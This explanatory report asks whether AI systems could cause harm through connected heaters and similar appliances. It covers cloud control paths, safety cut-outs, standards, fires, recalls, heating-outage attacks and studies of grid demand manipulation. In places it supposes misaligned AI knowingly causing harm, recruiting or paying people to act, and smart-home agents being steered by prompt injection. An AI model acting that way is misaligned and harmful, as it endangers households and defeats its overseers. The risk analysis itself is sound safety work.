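# Could an AI System Use Smart Heaters and Other Connected Appliances to Cause Harm?

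## What is a connected appliance, and how could an AI system come to control one?

A connected appliance is a household or industrial device with a processor and a network link that lets someone monitor or control it remotely. Engineers usually call it an Internet of Things (IoT) device. Thermostats, door locks, cameras, ovens and electric heaters all come in connected versions. The US standards institute NIST uses a stricter definition, under which the device must have at least one network interface and at least one sensor or actuator (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026, *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers*).

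An actuator is a part that changes something physical. *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019) gives heating coils, electronic door locks and robotic arms as examples, and warns that in the worst case an attacker could use such a device to endanger human safety. This raises the question of whether an AI system, which has no body, could hurt people through the equipment in their homes.

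### The path of one command

Suppose the owner of a Wi-Fi heater uses the maker's phone app to set the bedroom to 21 degrees. The app usually sends the request to the maker's cloud service (computers that the maker runs or rents), which passes it on to the heater. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2018) worked out this path for five large platforms, including Samsung's SmartThings, in *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices*.

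Anyone with the unlocked phone or the account password can send the command, and so can other software if the owner allows it. The heater maker Adax lets owners create a separate password for such software. Home Assistant is an open-source program for running a home, and its *Adax* page explains how to give it that password. Its *Mill* page, which covers another maker's heaters, lists a command that sets the room temperature and a setting for the heater's maximum power. The software holding such a password may be an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text.

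The cloud keeps a record of which account owns which heater, and checks requests against it. It also runs automation rules, such as one that starts the air conditioner above 70°F, so a command can originate there without a person sending it. *Sovereign* (2020), a proposal for smart homes under the user's own control, points out that the SmartThings cloud holds the identity of every device, enforces the access rules and can see all user commands. Staff with the right permissions, or an intruder in the maker's systems, could therefore issue or alter commands for a great many customers at once. This matters for demand manipulation, which means switching many high-power appliances at the same time to disturb the electricity grid.

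The cloud's checks can fail. Zhou and colleagues found that some clouds did not check permission before carrying out sensitive requests that appeared to come from a device. A flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit is called a vulnerability, and a working use of one is called an exploit. The team built several exploits, including one that let a stranger take over a device remotely. The makers confirmed the findings and fixed most of the flaws. Although the study is good evidence of where this design tends to fail, it is poor evidence of which products are open to attack today.

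The command travels from the cloud to the home router. The heater has already logged in to the cloud and keeps a connection open, so the router only relays traffic. On the five platforms that traffic was encrypted, and the researchers had to defeat the encryption to read it. Someone who controls the router can disconnect the heater from the cloud, but will find it much harder to change a command for 21 degrees into one for 30.

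Some appliances can also be controlled without going through the cloud. Tuya supplies smart-home electronics to many brands, and according to the documentation for TinyTuya's *Python module to interface with Tuya WiFi smart devices*, most Tuya devices also accept commands over the home network from software that has the device's key. Adax's local option shuts off cloud communication altogether, which disables the maker's app. Low-power devices without Wi-Fi need a hub to translate commands for them, and someone could issue commands from the hub too.

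*Inside a smart Infrared heater* describes a teardown that found a single control board carrying a Tuya Wi-Fi module, the TYWE1S. The module runs firmware, the software stored in a device that controls its hardware. Some Tuya devices use two chips, according to the *TuyaMCU* page of Tasmota, a replacement firmware that owners can install themselves. The Wi-Fi module handles the network, and a second chip controls the hardware in response to commands from the module or the buttons on the case. The maker can change the firmware by sending an update, and anyone else who manages to replace it can change what the heater does when it is set to 21 degrees.

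The last step is a relay, an electrical switch. In a simple heater, it either passes full mains power to the heating element or cuts it off. The firmware reads a temperature sensor and switches the relay on and off to keep the room near 21°C. Altered firmware could in principle keep the relay closed and the heating element on, whatever the app displayed. The remaining protection would then be hardware such as the thermal cut-out, which disconnects the heater when it gets too hot and usually works independently of the software.

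### How an appliance differs from a laptop

The most obvious difference is the amount of memory and storage. Hangzhou AiXiangJi Technology's *TYWE1S User Manual* lists 36 kilobytes of working memory and one megabyte of storage for the module in that infrared heater. Espressif's *ESP8685-WROOM-01 Datasheet* lists 400 kilobytes and four megabytes for a roomier module. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has about forty thousand times as much as the roomier module. Ordinary antivirus software will not fit on either module.

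Appliances also stay in use for a long time. Fagan and colleagues note that buyers often expect them to last for decades. The maker may have planned for only a few years. A security update, or patch, is new software from the maker that removes a vulnerability. The support period is the time for which the maker promises these updates, and security laws now affect its length. An appliance shows no visible change when this period ends. Fagan and colleagues give the example of a smart refrigerator that keeps food cold after its connected features have lost support. A heater would likewise keep heating, but any vulnerability found after support ended would remain.

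An owner may also be less likely to notice that an AI system has taken control of an appliance than of a laptop. People look at a laptop for hours a day but rarely look at a heater that works. Many appliances have no proper screen and depend on a phone app for anything complicated. Boeckl and colleagues describe many of them as "black boxes" that reveal little or nothing about their software or the outside services they contact, and some keep no security log that the owner can read.

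### Where an AI system might stand

The easiest way for an AI system to gain control of connected appliances is for the household to give it control. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) put language-model agents in charge of a Home Assistant installation with both real and simulated devices. Home Assistant has a built-in interface for language models that excludes administrative tasks, but the researchers chose a broader one that gave the agents more autonomy. Other people who want a useful assistant will be tempted to do the same.

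*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a test prompt that lists each room's devices, including heating, with their current state and permitted range of values. The model must answer only in machine instructions. *SMH-Bench* (2026), another test of smart-home agents, instructs the model to check a device's state before changing it, and gives as an example of good conduct asking whether to use the fan or the air conditioner when the living room is hot. An agent with this access can control the devices without exploiting a security vulnerability. A stranger might still steer the agent by prompt injection, which means hiding text in material the agent reads to make it follow the stranger's instructions.

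An AI system could instead break in from outside. Fagan, Megas and colleagues (2022) observe in *Profile of the IoT Core Baseline for Consumer IoT Products* that the phone app, the hub and the cloud service all have access to the device, which makes each a possible way in. The AI might find a new vulnerability, use a known one that the owner never patched, or obtain a password. Many compromised devices controlled by one operator form a botnet. The best-known example, Mirai, helped prompt a US executive order on cybersecurity.

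The idea that the AI might run on the appliance itself is much stranger. This would require an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or a stolen copy of a closed one. The appliance would also need room for the model, and even small language models take up hundreds of megabytes. A heater does have room for a small malicious program that takes orders from a model running elsewhere. Such a program might be a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Popular accounts tend to confuse a worm on the heater with an AI on the heater.

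Finally, the AI could pay people to act instead of controlling the appliance itself. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post that collects ways for a bodiless AI to affect the world, credits Karl von Wendt with the argument that a human dictator cannot invade a country alone either. The comparison shows that a body is unnecessary, but it is weaker on how the AI would recruit helpers, since a dictator starts with an army that already obeys.

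### Three origins of harm

An AI system in any of these positions could cause harm for different reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts these reasons by which party, if any, has bad intent.

A person who directs the AI to do harm is misusing it. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simulated smart-home agent with tools for setting devices, viewing cameras and unlocking doors. Its harmful scenarios include harassing a former partner through access that the user kept after the relationship, pressuring a tenant over rent, and disabling carbon monoxide detectors. The means are ordinary, since the tool that turns on the living-room lights could also be used to disturb a guest at night, and a user who still has access after a breakup does not need to hack anything.

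In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing it, and nobody intends the harm. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Similarly, a home agent might turn on a bedroom heater when asked, not knowing that a blanket is lying over it.

The remaining case is an AI that pursues something nobody asked for. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment and define it as the AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include even a bias that training has left in the model, so the line between misalignment and a mistake is less sharp than the definition suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, instead group unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions, separate from malicious use.

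The finer division is more useful for appliances because the remedies differ. Testing catches many mistakes but does little against a determined human, who will look for whatever the tests missed. A real case can also have more than one origin. Shah and colleagues, for example, mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person.

### A chain of conditions

Zhou and colleagues mention a scenario in which many things have to go right for an attacker. A home has a rule that opens the windows when the temperature passes a threshold. A burglar who gains access to the smart heater keeps it at its highest setting until the windows open, then climbs in.

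Access to the heater is only the start. The burglar also needs enough control to hold the setting. The heater must be powerful enough to warm the room past the threshold on that particular day, and the home must have motorised windows and that rule. And for as long as the warming takes, nobody may come home, feel the heat and turn the thing off. Every route from an AI system to physical harm has this shape: access, control, a physical effect, and no timely human intervention. In terms of probability,

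$$P(\text{harm}) = P(A)\cdot P(C \mid A)\cdot P(E \mid A, C)\cdot P(N \mid A, C, E),$$

where $A$ is access, $C$ control, $E$ a dangerous physical effect and $N$ the absence of timely intervention. No factor exceeds one, so the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. Take invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.5. The result is about 0.004, and an AI so skilled that access became certain would raise it only to 0.0045. Better hacking does very little if the physical effect is the weak link.

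This reasoning is limited because the 0.004 figure covers only one attempt on one home. Across a million similar heaters, it would mean about 4,000 harmful outcomes. The risks to different homes are also not independent, since a single flaw in a manufacturer's cloud service could expose all of its customers' heaters at once. An AI that fails by one route may also try another.

The main obstacle to an AI causing harm also depends on how it reaches the appliance. An agent that the household has installed already has access and control, so safety depends on what the heater can physically do and whether anyone is watching. Bengio and colleagues stress that agents act autonomously, which gives people less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage. For an intruder, the main obstacle may be gaining access, and for an AI running on the device it is the lack of memory. An AI that hires someone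 has to persuade that person to act, and they may work out what the job is for and refuse to finish it.

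## How much harm can a single heater do?

If an intruder or an AI agent had complete control of a heater's software, the possible harm would depend on how much power the heater can draw and on parts that software cannot control. Many plug-in heaters draw at most 1,500 watts. The resistance of the heating element and the mains voltage set that limit, so altered firmware could keep the heater on all night but could not raise its power to 3,000 watts. The heater could still start a fire or overheat a room, and in winter it could do harm by staying off.

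### Protections that work without software

| Protection | What triggers it | Does it depend on software? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room reaches the chosen temperature | Yes, in a connected heater: the firmware reads the sensor and switches the relay |
| Thermal cut-out | The inside of the heater gets too hot | Usually not: the heat itself bends a metal strip, expands a fluid or melts a link, and this opens the circuit |
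| Tip-over switch | The heater falls over | It varies: a mechanical switch in the power line does not, but a tilt sensor that the firmware reads does |
| Fuse | Too much current flows through the plug or appliance | No |
| Circuit breaker | Too much current flows through the household circuit | No |

Fuses and circuit breakers may not stop a heater that someone has maliciously left on, because they respond to excess current and the heater draws its normal current. A 1,500-watt heater draws 12.5 amps at 120 volts, which is below the 15-amp limit of a common American circuit, and about 6.5 amps at 230 volts, which is half of what the fuse in a British plug allows. The breaker might trip if other appliances share the circuit, but this isn't a reliable safeguard.

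Once the firmware stops following the thermostat setting, the thermal cut-out is the main remaining protection. It opens at the same temperature whether a worn relay or altered firmware kept the current flowing, but it responds only to the temperature inside the heater. A blanket over the heater traps heat and will usually trip the cut-out, but a curtain close to a glowing element might scorch while the inside of the heater stays within its normal range. The cut-out also does not protect a person from overheating.

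### What the safety standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 60335 covers the safety of household appliances, and IEC 60730 covers the automatic controls inside them, such as thermostats and cut-outs. The general part of IEC 60335 is in its sixth edition, from 2020. *Amendment 1* (2025) updated that edition and refers to the 2022 edition of the general part of IEC 60730.

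Both standards assume that parts will fail. IEC 60730 sorts control functions into three classes by how much safety depends on them. Safety does not rely on a Class A function, such as that of an ordinary room thermostat. A Class B function prevents an unsafe state in the appliance, and a Class C function prevents special hazards such as an explosion. Software that performs a Class B or Class C function has to detect faults in its own processor and memory and respond safely. IEC 60335 has its own list of such faults in Annex R.

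Hardware has to fail safely too. Some cut-outs sense heat through a capillary, a thin tube of fluid that expands as it warms. The IEC amendment requires these to be "type 2.K", meaning a break in the sensing part must not raise the temperature at which the cut-out trips. The amendment also relaxes an endurance requirement for some controls if the appliance stays safe with the control short-circuited. A well-designed heater can therefore avoid becoming a fire hazard even if its thermostat fails completely.

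IEC lists a new Annex U among the changes in the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1. The annex deals with unauthorised access and failed transmissions over public networks. According to *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a guide from the large product-testing company UL, an appliance must operate safely without relying on remote communication, and its own controls must take priority over remote ones. It must also identify users or devices, verify their identity with cryptography and check what they are allowed to do.

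The maker has to keep the software for network communication separate from the rest. IEC's amendment accepts either separate processors or one processor with properly separated routines and memory. The two-chip Tuya design could satisfy this, but an intruder in the Wi-Fi module still controls the heater if the second chip carries out whatever the module sends.

According to UL, Annex U does not apply to an appliance that meets the relevant safety clauses without relying on software. This exemption makes sense for fire safety, since a heater with an adequate hardware cut-out does not need secure software to avoid overheating. But a stranger may still be able to set the bedroom to the heater's maximum temperature, and preventing that is mostly a matter for cybersecurity law.

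Another gap is that heaters already in people's homes may follow the fifth edition, which has no Annex U. The sixth edition applies to a type of appliance only after IEC has written a matching edition of the separate part for that type, and UL notes that makers may still have to use older versions until then.

Under the amendment, testers apply a list of electronic faults one at a time to appliances with a cover that shields users from harmful light. This is a sensible way to test for random breakdowns, because two rarely happen together, but an intruder who controls the firmware could cause several faults at once. That is a strong argument for a cut-out that the firmware cannot influence, even where the standard would accept protection in software.

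### Fires and recalls

Ordinary heaters still cause deadly fires. *Keep Warm and Safe This Winter* (2026), from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), reports that portable heaters accounted for an average of about 1,600 fires, 70 deaths and 150 injuries a year from 2020 to 2022. Fireplaces and chimneys accounted for nearly ten times as many fires, 15,400 a year, but only 30 deaths. Portable heaters therefore had about 4.4 deaths per hundred fires, compared with 0.2 for fireplaces and chimneys.

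Other totals are much higher because they count more kinds of equipment. Carrier Management (2026) reported National Fire Protection Association estimates of 37,365 home-heating fires and 417 deaths a year from 2020 to 2024. Space heaters and heating stoves together accounted for 73% of those deaths, or about 300 a year. For 2017 to 2019, the U.S. Fire Administration's *Heating Fire Safety* attributes 3% of home heating fires to portable heaters, but 41% of the fatal ones. The totals vary, but all the sources show that space-heater fires are unusually deadly.

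The North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal attributes 54% of deaths in home heating fires to equipment that was too close to furniture, clothing, bedding or something else that burns. A remote intruder can't push a heater up against a bed, but they could switch on one that someone had left there, and could do it while the household was asleep or away.

CPSC advises people to keep portable heaters at least three feet from anything that burns, and to turn them off before going to sleep. Remote control weakens the second precaution, because the heater could be switched back on during the night. A smart plug creates the same problem for an old heater with a mechanical switch. If the switch is left on, whoever controls the plug can turn the heater on. CPSC also tells people to plug electric heaters directly into a wall outlet, which would rule out using a smart plug.

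None of these figures separates connected heaters from ordinary ones, so recalls are better evidence about connected heaters. In November 2024, Govee recalled about 512,500 smart heaters in the United States and 48,600 in Canada. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) attributes the hazard to the wireless control features, which kept the heaters from meeting UL 1278, a voluntary American safety standard. The companies behind the heaters had received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn.

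This recall shows that adding remote control to a heater can create a fire risk even without an attacker. The heaters were on sale from September 2021 to September 2024 without meeting the standard. There were few reports, about one for every 4,500 heaters sold in the United States, but many owners probably never report a problem. CPSC did not link any of the seven fires to a particular remote command, so the recall is not evidence that anyone started them over the internet.

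A smaller recall in July 2024 covered about 99,400 heaters that could turn on without user input (CPSC, *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards*, 2024). The importer, Atomi, knew of one such event and no injuries. CPSC gave no cause, so the fault may have been in the software or in the electronics. In either case, the fire risk would be the same if a heater turned on with a duvet against it.

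Govee and Atomi both offered refunds and told owners to cut the power cord. Neither offered a software update as the remedy. The companies may have found a refund simpler, or the heaters may have needed different hardware. A maker that can update a connected appliance may still not be able to repair a safety defect remotely.

### How hot can the room get?

A heater can also hurt someone without setting fire to anything. A room that is warmer than the outdoors loses heat, and it loses more as the difference grows. The temperature stops rising when the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. At that point

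$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{H},$$

where $\Delta T$ is how much warmer the room is than the outdoors, $P$ is the heater's power in watts and $H$ is the room's heat loss in watts per degree of difference.

If a well-insulated room loses 50 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, a 1,500-watt heater will eventually make it 30 degrees warmer. If the room loses 100 watts per degree, because of thin walls or an open door, the difference is only 15 degrees. On a 5°C night, the first room would reach 35°C, which is dangerous, and the second would reach 20°C, which is barely adequate. On a 20°C summer night, the rooms would reach 50°C and 35°C, unless the heater's own cut-out switched it off first.

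These are final temperatures, and a room takes hours to approach them. If the room and its contents store $C$ joules per degree, the temperature after $t$ seconds is

$$T(t) = T_{\infty} + (T_0 - T_{\infty})\,e^{-tH/C},$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature and $T_{\infty}$ the final one. Suppose that the well-insulated room stores one million joules per degree, an invented but reasonable figure for a small furnished room. Starting from 21°C, it would take about five and a half hours to reach 30°C. Heavy walls would slow this down further.

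That gives a healthy adult plenty of time to wake up, feel hot, and open a window or unplug the heater. An infant can't do this and may be under blankets chosen for a cooler room. A frail person may be unable to get out of bed, and some illnesses and medicines make it harder to sweat or to notice the heat. Skin is normally around 35°C, so in a room at that temperature the body can lose heat only by sweating. An elderly person alone in such a room for a whole night could die.

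In an empty room, the main result is a larger electricity bill, since the heater would use 36 kilowatt-hours a day. The harm could be greater if there is a pet in the room or bedding against the heater.

For most rooms and most people, the heater's limited physical effect is the main obstacle to causing harm. But an attacker who knew which home had a helpless person in a small, well-insulated bedroom would be much more likely to succeed than one who picked a heater at random. An AI agent that runs the household might already know this.

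### When the heating stays off

With the heater off, $P$ is zero and the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature. The hardware protections can't prevent this, because the cut-out, the tip-over switch, the fuse and the breaker can only cut the power. An attacker who wants to make a home cold therefore faces fewer obstacles than one who wants to start a fire, at least if the home has no other source of heat.

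The clearest consumer case was an accident. In December 2015 Nest, a thermostat maker, sent its customers a software update with a bug. According to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016), the bug drained the thermostats' batteries and eventually shut them down. The bug did not show up until January, when much of the United States was very cold.

NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprint of a New York Times column, gives the most detail. The columnist had set his thermostat to 70°F (21°C) but woke at 4 a.m. to a crying baby in a room at 64°F (18°C). That is uncomfortable rather than dangerous, but he noted that a freezing house can seriously harm babies and people who are old or ill. Pipes can also freeze and burst in an empty home. He wrote only that an "untold number" of customers were affected.

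Nest had fixed the problem for 99.5% of its customers by the time of the column. Some had to follow a nine-step procedure that included taking the thermostat off the wall and charging it for at least 75 minutes in total. People who were away from home could not do this. The case is good evidence that one bad update can turn off the heating in many homes at once. An intruder who controlled a manufacturer's update system could presumably do the same on purpose.

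The other well-known cases involved industrial or building controls. In autumn 2016, a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic, hit the heating controls of two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. IBTimes UK's *Hackers leave Finnish residents cold after DDoS attack knocks out heating systems* reports that the controllers rebooted every five minutes until they stopped working. Residents lost heating and hot water in freezing weather.

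Reports differ on how long this lasted. According to the head of Valtia, the building manager, it began at noon on 1 November and ended on the afternoon of 3 November, ITPro's *DDoS attacks leave Finland housing without heating* reports. In Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*, he estimates that the attack began in late October. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) says the buildings had no heat from 3 to 4 November. The attack and the loss of heating may not have covered the same days, so the outage could have lasted from a day to about a week. None of these reports gives the number of residents.

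The attackers could stop the heating without sending it a single valid command, by keeping its controllers too busy to work. They may not have cared that the controllers ran the heating, since a maintenance specialist told Metropolitan.fi that they had scanned networks for vulnerable devices. The equipment could heat the buildings without an internet connection, so the repair was as simple as the attack. OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016) recounts that a technician went to the buildings and took the hardware off the internet. Valtia switched the systems to manual and put them behind firewalls.

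The largest of these cases was a deliberate attack on district heating, in which one company supplies heat to many buildings. It began in Lviv, Ukraine, on the evening of 22 January 2024, in sub-zero weather. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) links the attack to FrostyGoop, malicious software that sends commands to industrial equipment. According to the paper, the attackers made heating controllers report false measurements, so the system ran incorrectly and customers lost heat. The attackers may have first entered the company's network nine months earlier.

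Accounts of the scale differ. Graham and colleagues, who work for the security firm Dragos, report that the attack affected over 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described more than 600 households and a quick recovery in The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*. Both figures come from the SBU, since Dragos got its details from a centre within that agency. Someone may have confused buildings with households. Six hundred households would mean perhaps two thousand people, while 600 buildings would mean tens of thousands, in a district of about 100,000 residents.

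Trout Software's *FrostyGoop Malware Report* relays a lower estimate from an industrial security mailing list, which cites official Ukrainian sources. By that estimate, 324 heating units lost service, with half of the heat restored after six hours and all of it after 13. The report also questions whether FrostyGoop had any part in the attack. The estimate is second-hand, and Trout Software sells security products, as does Dragos. The safest reading is that at least several hundred homes lost heating for between half a day and two days.

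A more recent attack had less effect on residents. In December 2025, attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers' aim was purely destructive, but the operators responded quickly and the heat supply continued. In Finland, too, people on site ended the problem. A household has no such staff, though it can usually find another heater or somewhere else to sleep.

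These accounts describe cold homes but no deaths, and nothing in them suggests that an AI system took part. The Lviv and Polish cases involved organised attackers and industrial equipment, so they are weak evidence about what someone could do with a consumer heater. The cases do show that a serious attack on heating is easier where one set of controls serves many homes. An attacker who switched many separate household heaters at once would be targeting the electricity grid instead.

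### Devices that are more dangerous to misuse

A gas boiler can do more harm than an electric heater because bad combustion or a blocked flue can fill a home with carbon monoxide. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission attributes such poisoning to incorrect installation, poor maintenance, defective or blocked vents, and misuse. A remote command can't block a flue, and burner controls tend to fall under Class C in IEC 60730, which has the strictest requirements for software faults. Turning the boiler off in a freeze is a much easier way to misuse it.

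Cooking appliances are a more plausible fire risk, since cooking is the leading cause of home fires, according to figures reported by Carrier Management. An oven at least encloses its heat in an insulated box, but a hob may have a pan of oil or a tea towel on it when nobody is in the kitchen. The IEC (2024) standard for cooking appliances added requirements for remote operation of ovens and remote automatic regulation of induction hobs.

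Unlocking a connected door lock can let a violent person in. The burglar in Zhou and colleagues' scenario would not need the heater if they controlled the front-door lock. A lock that stays shut could also trap people during a fire, although many locks have a mechanical handle on the inside to prevent this.

Someone who gained control of a medical device would be far closer to killing a person than someone who gained control of a heater. An insulin pump, for example, delivers a drug straight into the body, and a large overdose can kill within hours, possibly while the wearer sleeps. The attacker doesn't need a small room or a frail victim. However, medical devices are less common than heaters and have to meet much stricter safety rules.

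## Could many heaters switched together cause a blackout?

Every heater in a country draws on the same electricity grid, so if someone switched on enough of them at the same moment, the grid could run short of power before its power stations could respond. Recent simulations suggest that this would take roughly 700,000 heaters or more on a grid the size of Britain's, and several million on the largest grids. Even then, an automatic power cut for some customers is more likely than the collapse of the whole grid.

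### Why supply has to match demand

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must generate almost exactly as much as customers use from one second to the next. Mains electricity is alternating current, which keeps reversing direction. The grid's frequency is the number of full cycles per second, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.

In most large power stations, the generators rotate in step with this frequency. When customers suddenly draw more power than the stations are producing, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If demand suddenly drops, they speed up and the frequency rises. Either change can damage the machines if it goes too far.

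Heavy generators resist changes in speed. This inertia slows the fall in frequency for the first few seconds but can't stop it. Reserves then have to make up the shortage. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) lists Sweden's reserves. Up to 100 megawatts (MW) responds in about a second, and several hundred more within seconds. Slower reserves come in over the next 15 minutes.

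If the reserves can't keep up, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers. In Sweden and Britain, this load shedding begins when the grid's frequency falls to 48.8 Hz. Below 47.5 Hz, large power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. The whole grid can then go down, and restarting it may take days.

Grid operators already plan for sudden shortages, because power stations break down. The usual rule, known as N-1, is that the grid must survive the loss of any single component, including its largest power station. Sweden's grid survived a larger loss in April 2023, when, according to Myrén and colleagues, a maintenance failure disconnected several generators, including two nuclear reactors, and removed 2,130 MW. The frequency fell to 49.3 Hz in eight seconds and then recovered without any load shedding. To create a shortage of that size, someone would have to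 switch on about 1.4 million space heaters of 1,500 watts each.

### How fast the frequency falls

Before any reserve responds, the frequency falls at a rate of

$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

hertz per second. Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the sudden gap between demand and supply, and $S$ is the combined rated power of the generators that are running. $H$, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which those generators could supply their rated power from the energy of their rotation alone.

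The formula comes from that energy, which is $HS$ at normal speed. Rotational energy varies with the square of speed, so a 1% drop in frequency releases about 2% of the energy, which is why the formula contains a 2. The frequency falls just fast enough for the energy released each second to fill the gap $\Delta P$.

Take a grid with $S$ = 50 gigawatts (50,000 MW), $H$ = 4 seconds and $f_0$ = 50 Hz. If someone switched on 600,000 electric water heaters of 5 kilowatts each, demand would rise by 3,000 MW, and the frequency would start to fall at

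$$\frac{50 \times 3{,}000}{2 \times 4 \times 50{,}000} = 0.375 \text{ Hz per second.}$$

At that rate, the frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz in 3.2 seconds if no reserve responded. The same number of 1.5-kilowatt space heaters would add only 900 MW. The frequency would then fall at about 0.11 Hz per second and take almost 11 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, giving the fast reserves much more time to respond.

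Many grids are losing inertia because wind and solar farms usually connect through electronics instead of heavy machines that turn in step with the grid. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that Britain's operator now aims for at least 96 gigajoules of rotational energy, down from 140 in 2022. With 96 gigajoules instead of the 200 in this example, the 900 MW from the space heaters would make the frequency fall about twice as fast, at 0.23 Hz per second. Batteries can partly compensate because they deliver power within about a second.

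### How many heaters would count?

*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026) gives Continental Europe's main fast reserve as 3,450 MW in 2026. Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW, enough to cover the simultaneous loss of two nuclear units. The Nordic grid is designed to cover the loss of up to 1,450 MW. The 900 MW from the space heaters is below all three figures. The 3,000 MW from the water heaters is above the Texas minimum and the Nordic limit, and 450 MW below the European reserve.

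These examples use 600,000 appliances because the Mirai botnet reached about that size, but Mirai ran mostly on devices such as cameras and routers, which use only a few watts each. Few heater makers have that many connected products in one country. Even the roughly half a million Govee heaters recalled in the United States would add only about 770 MW if they all ran at 1,500 watts, and that load would be split among the country's three main grids.

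A command to switch on would also increase demand from only some of the compromised heaters. Heaters that are already on, unplugged or disconnected from Wi-Fi would add nothing. A water heater full of hot water may not start either, since its thermostat can keep the heating element off.

If 30% of the 600,000 space heaters are already on, 20% of the others are unplugged, and 20% of those left are offline, the extra demand drops from 900 MW to about 400 MW and the initial fall in frequency slows to 0.05 Hz per second. These percentages are invented for illustration. In the same example, switching heaters off would remove at most 270 MW of demand, because it affects only the 30% that are on.

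### The dispute over the original claim

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) was among the first papers to simulate demand manipulation in detail. It assumed that an attacker already controlled the appliances and examined the effect on the grid. In a small test grid with nine connection points and 315 MW of demand, a sudden 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect.

In their most alarming simulation, which used a detailed model of the Polish grid in 2008, a 1% rise in demand, equal to about 210,000 air conditioners, caused a cascade of line failures. When a power line carries too much current, a relay disconnects it. The power it carried then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The simulated cascade disconnected 263 lines and cut off supply to 86% of demand.

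Even without causing an outage, the attack could raise the cost of generating power. Soltan and colleagues calculated that a 5% rise in demand could increase that cost by 20%, because the operator would have to buy reserve power at higher prices.

In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) objected that these simulations left out important protections. Soltan and colleagues had not included load shedding in their frequency simulations, and they had removed a power line from the simulated grid as soon as its load exceeded its rating. An overloaded line does heat up and sag, but operators can run it above its rating for a while in an emergency.

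Huang and colleagues added these details to a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and about 82,000 MW of demand. They had agreed not to name the grid. A 1% rise in demand, close to the 900 MW in the space-heater example, lowered the frequency from 60 Hz to 59.875 Hz and triggered no protection. A 10% rise, which would take over eight million air conditioners, triggered load shedding that cut off 5% of demand, and the grid stabilised.

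They then tried a 30% rise in demand, equivalent to about 24 million air conditioners. Parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies and began to behave as separate islands, but the grid did not collapse. A sudden 30% drop in demand caused a quarter of the generating capacity to disconnect before the frequency settled.

The two teams also disagree about the Polish result. Huang and colleagues argue that a grid that fails after a 1% rise in demand probably breaks the N-1 rule, because losing one large power station would be a bigger shock. Soltan and colleagues had already pointed out that the two events load the lines differently, since extra demand appears all over the grid and a power station fails in one place. They are right, but the objection is still persuasive, because it's hard to believe that this difference would turn a 210 MW shortage into the loss of 86% of demand on a well-run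 grid.

Still, Huang and colleagues' findings are less reassuring than their title suggests. Cutting off 5% of demand on the grid they studied would disconnect about 4,100 MW, which the affected customers would reasonably call a blackout. They also assumed that every protection works, though they acknowledge that some past blackouts began when an operator believed the grid was secure but a protective device had the wrong settings.

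*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) confirmed the main finding of the 2019 paper, which Cardenas had also worked on: existing protections usually defeat an attacker who switches appliances without knowing anything about the state of the grid. But in its simulations, an attacker who did have this knowledge could cause a widespread collapse with fewer appliances.

The paper's main model represents the New England grid, with 39 connection points and about 6,100 MW of demand. The attacker controls 150,000 appliances of 3 kilowatts each. On the test grid with nine connection points, the better version of the attack scored 93% on a measure that penalises both failed attacks and missed opportunities, while the earlier attacks scored zero.

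It is uncertain how far this result applies to larger grids. The 150,000 appliances amount to more than 7% of demand in the 39-point model. On a 50,000 MW grid, the same share would be about 3,700 MW, or nearly 2.5 million space heaters. Shekari and colleagues defend their model by saying it is larger than the New York and California systems combined, but its demand can't be, since California's alone has exceeded 50,000 MW.

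The attack also depends on the attacker having accurate data on generation and consumption. An average error of 5% in that data reduced the score by about a quarter. Shekari and colleagues also tested a defence that starts load shedding where voltage is falling fastest, and it made the attack much less successful.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

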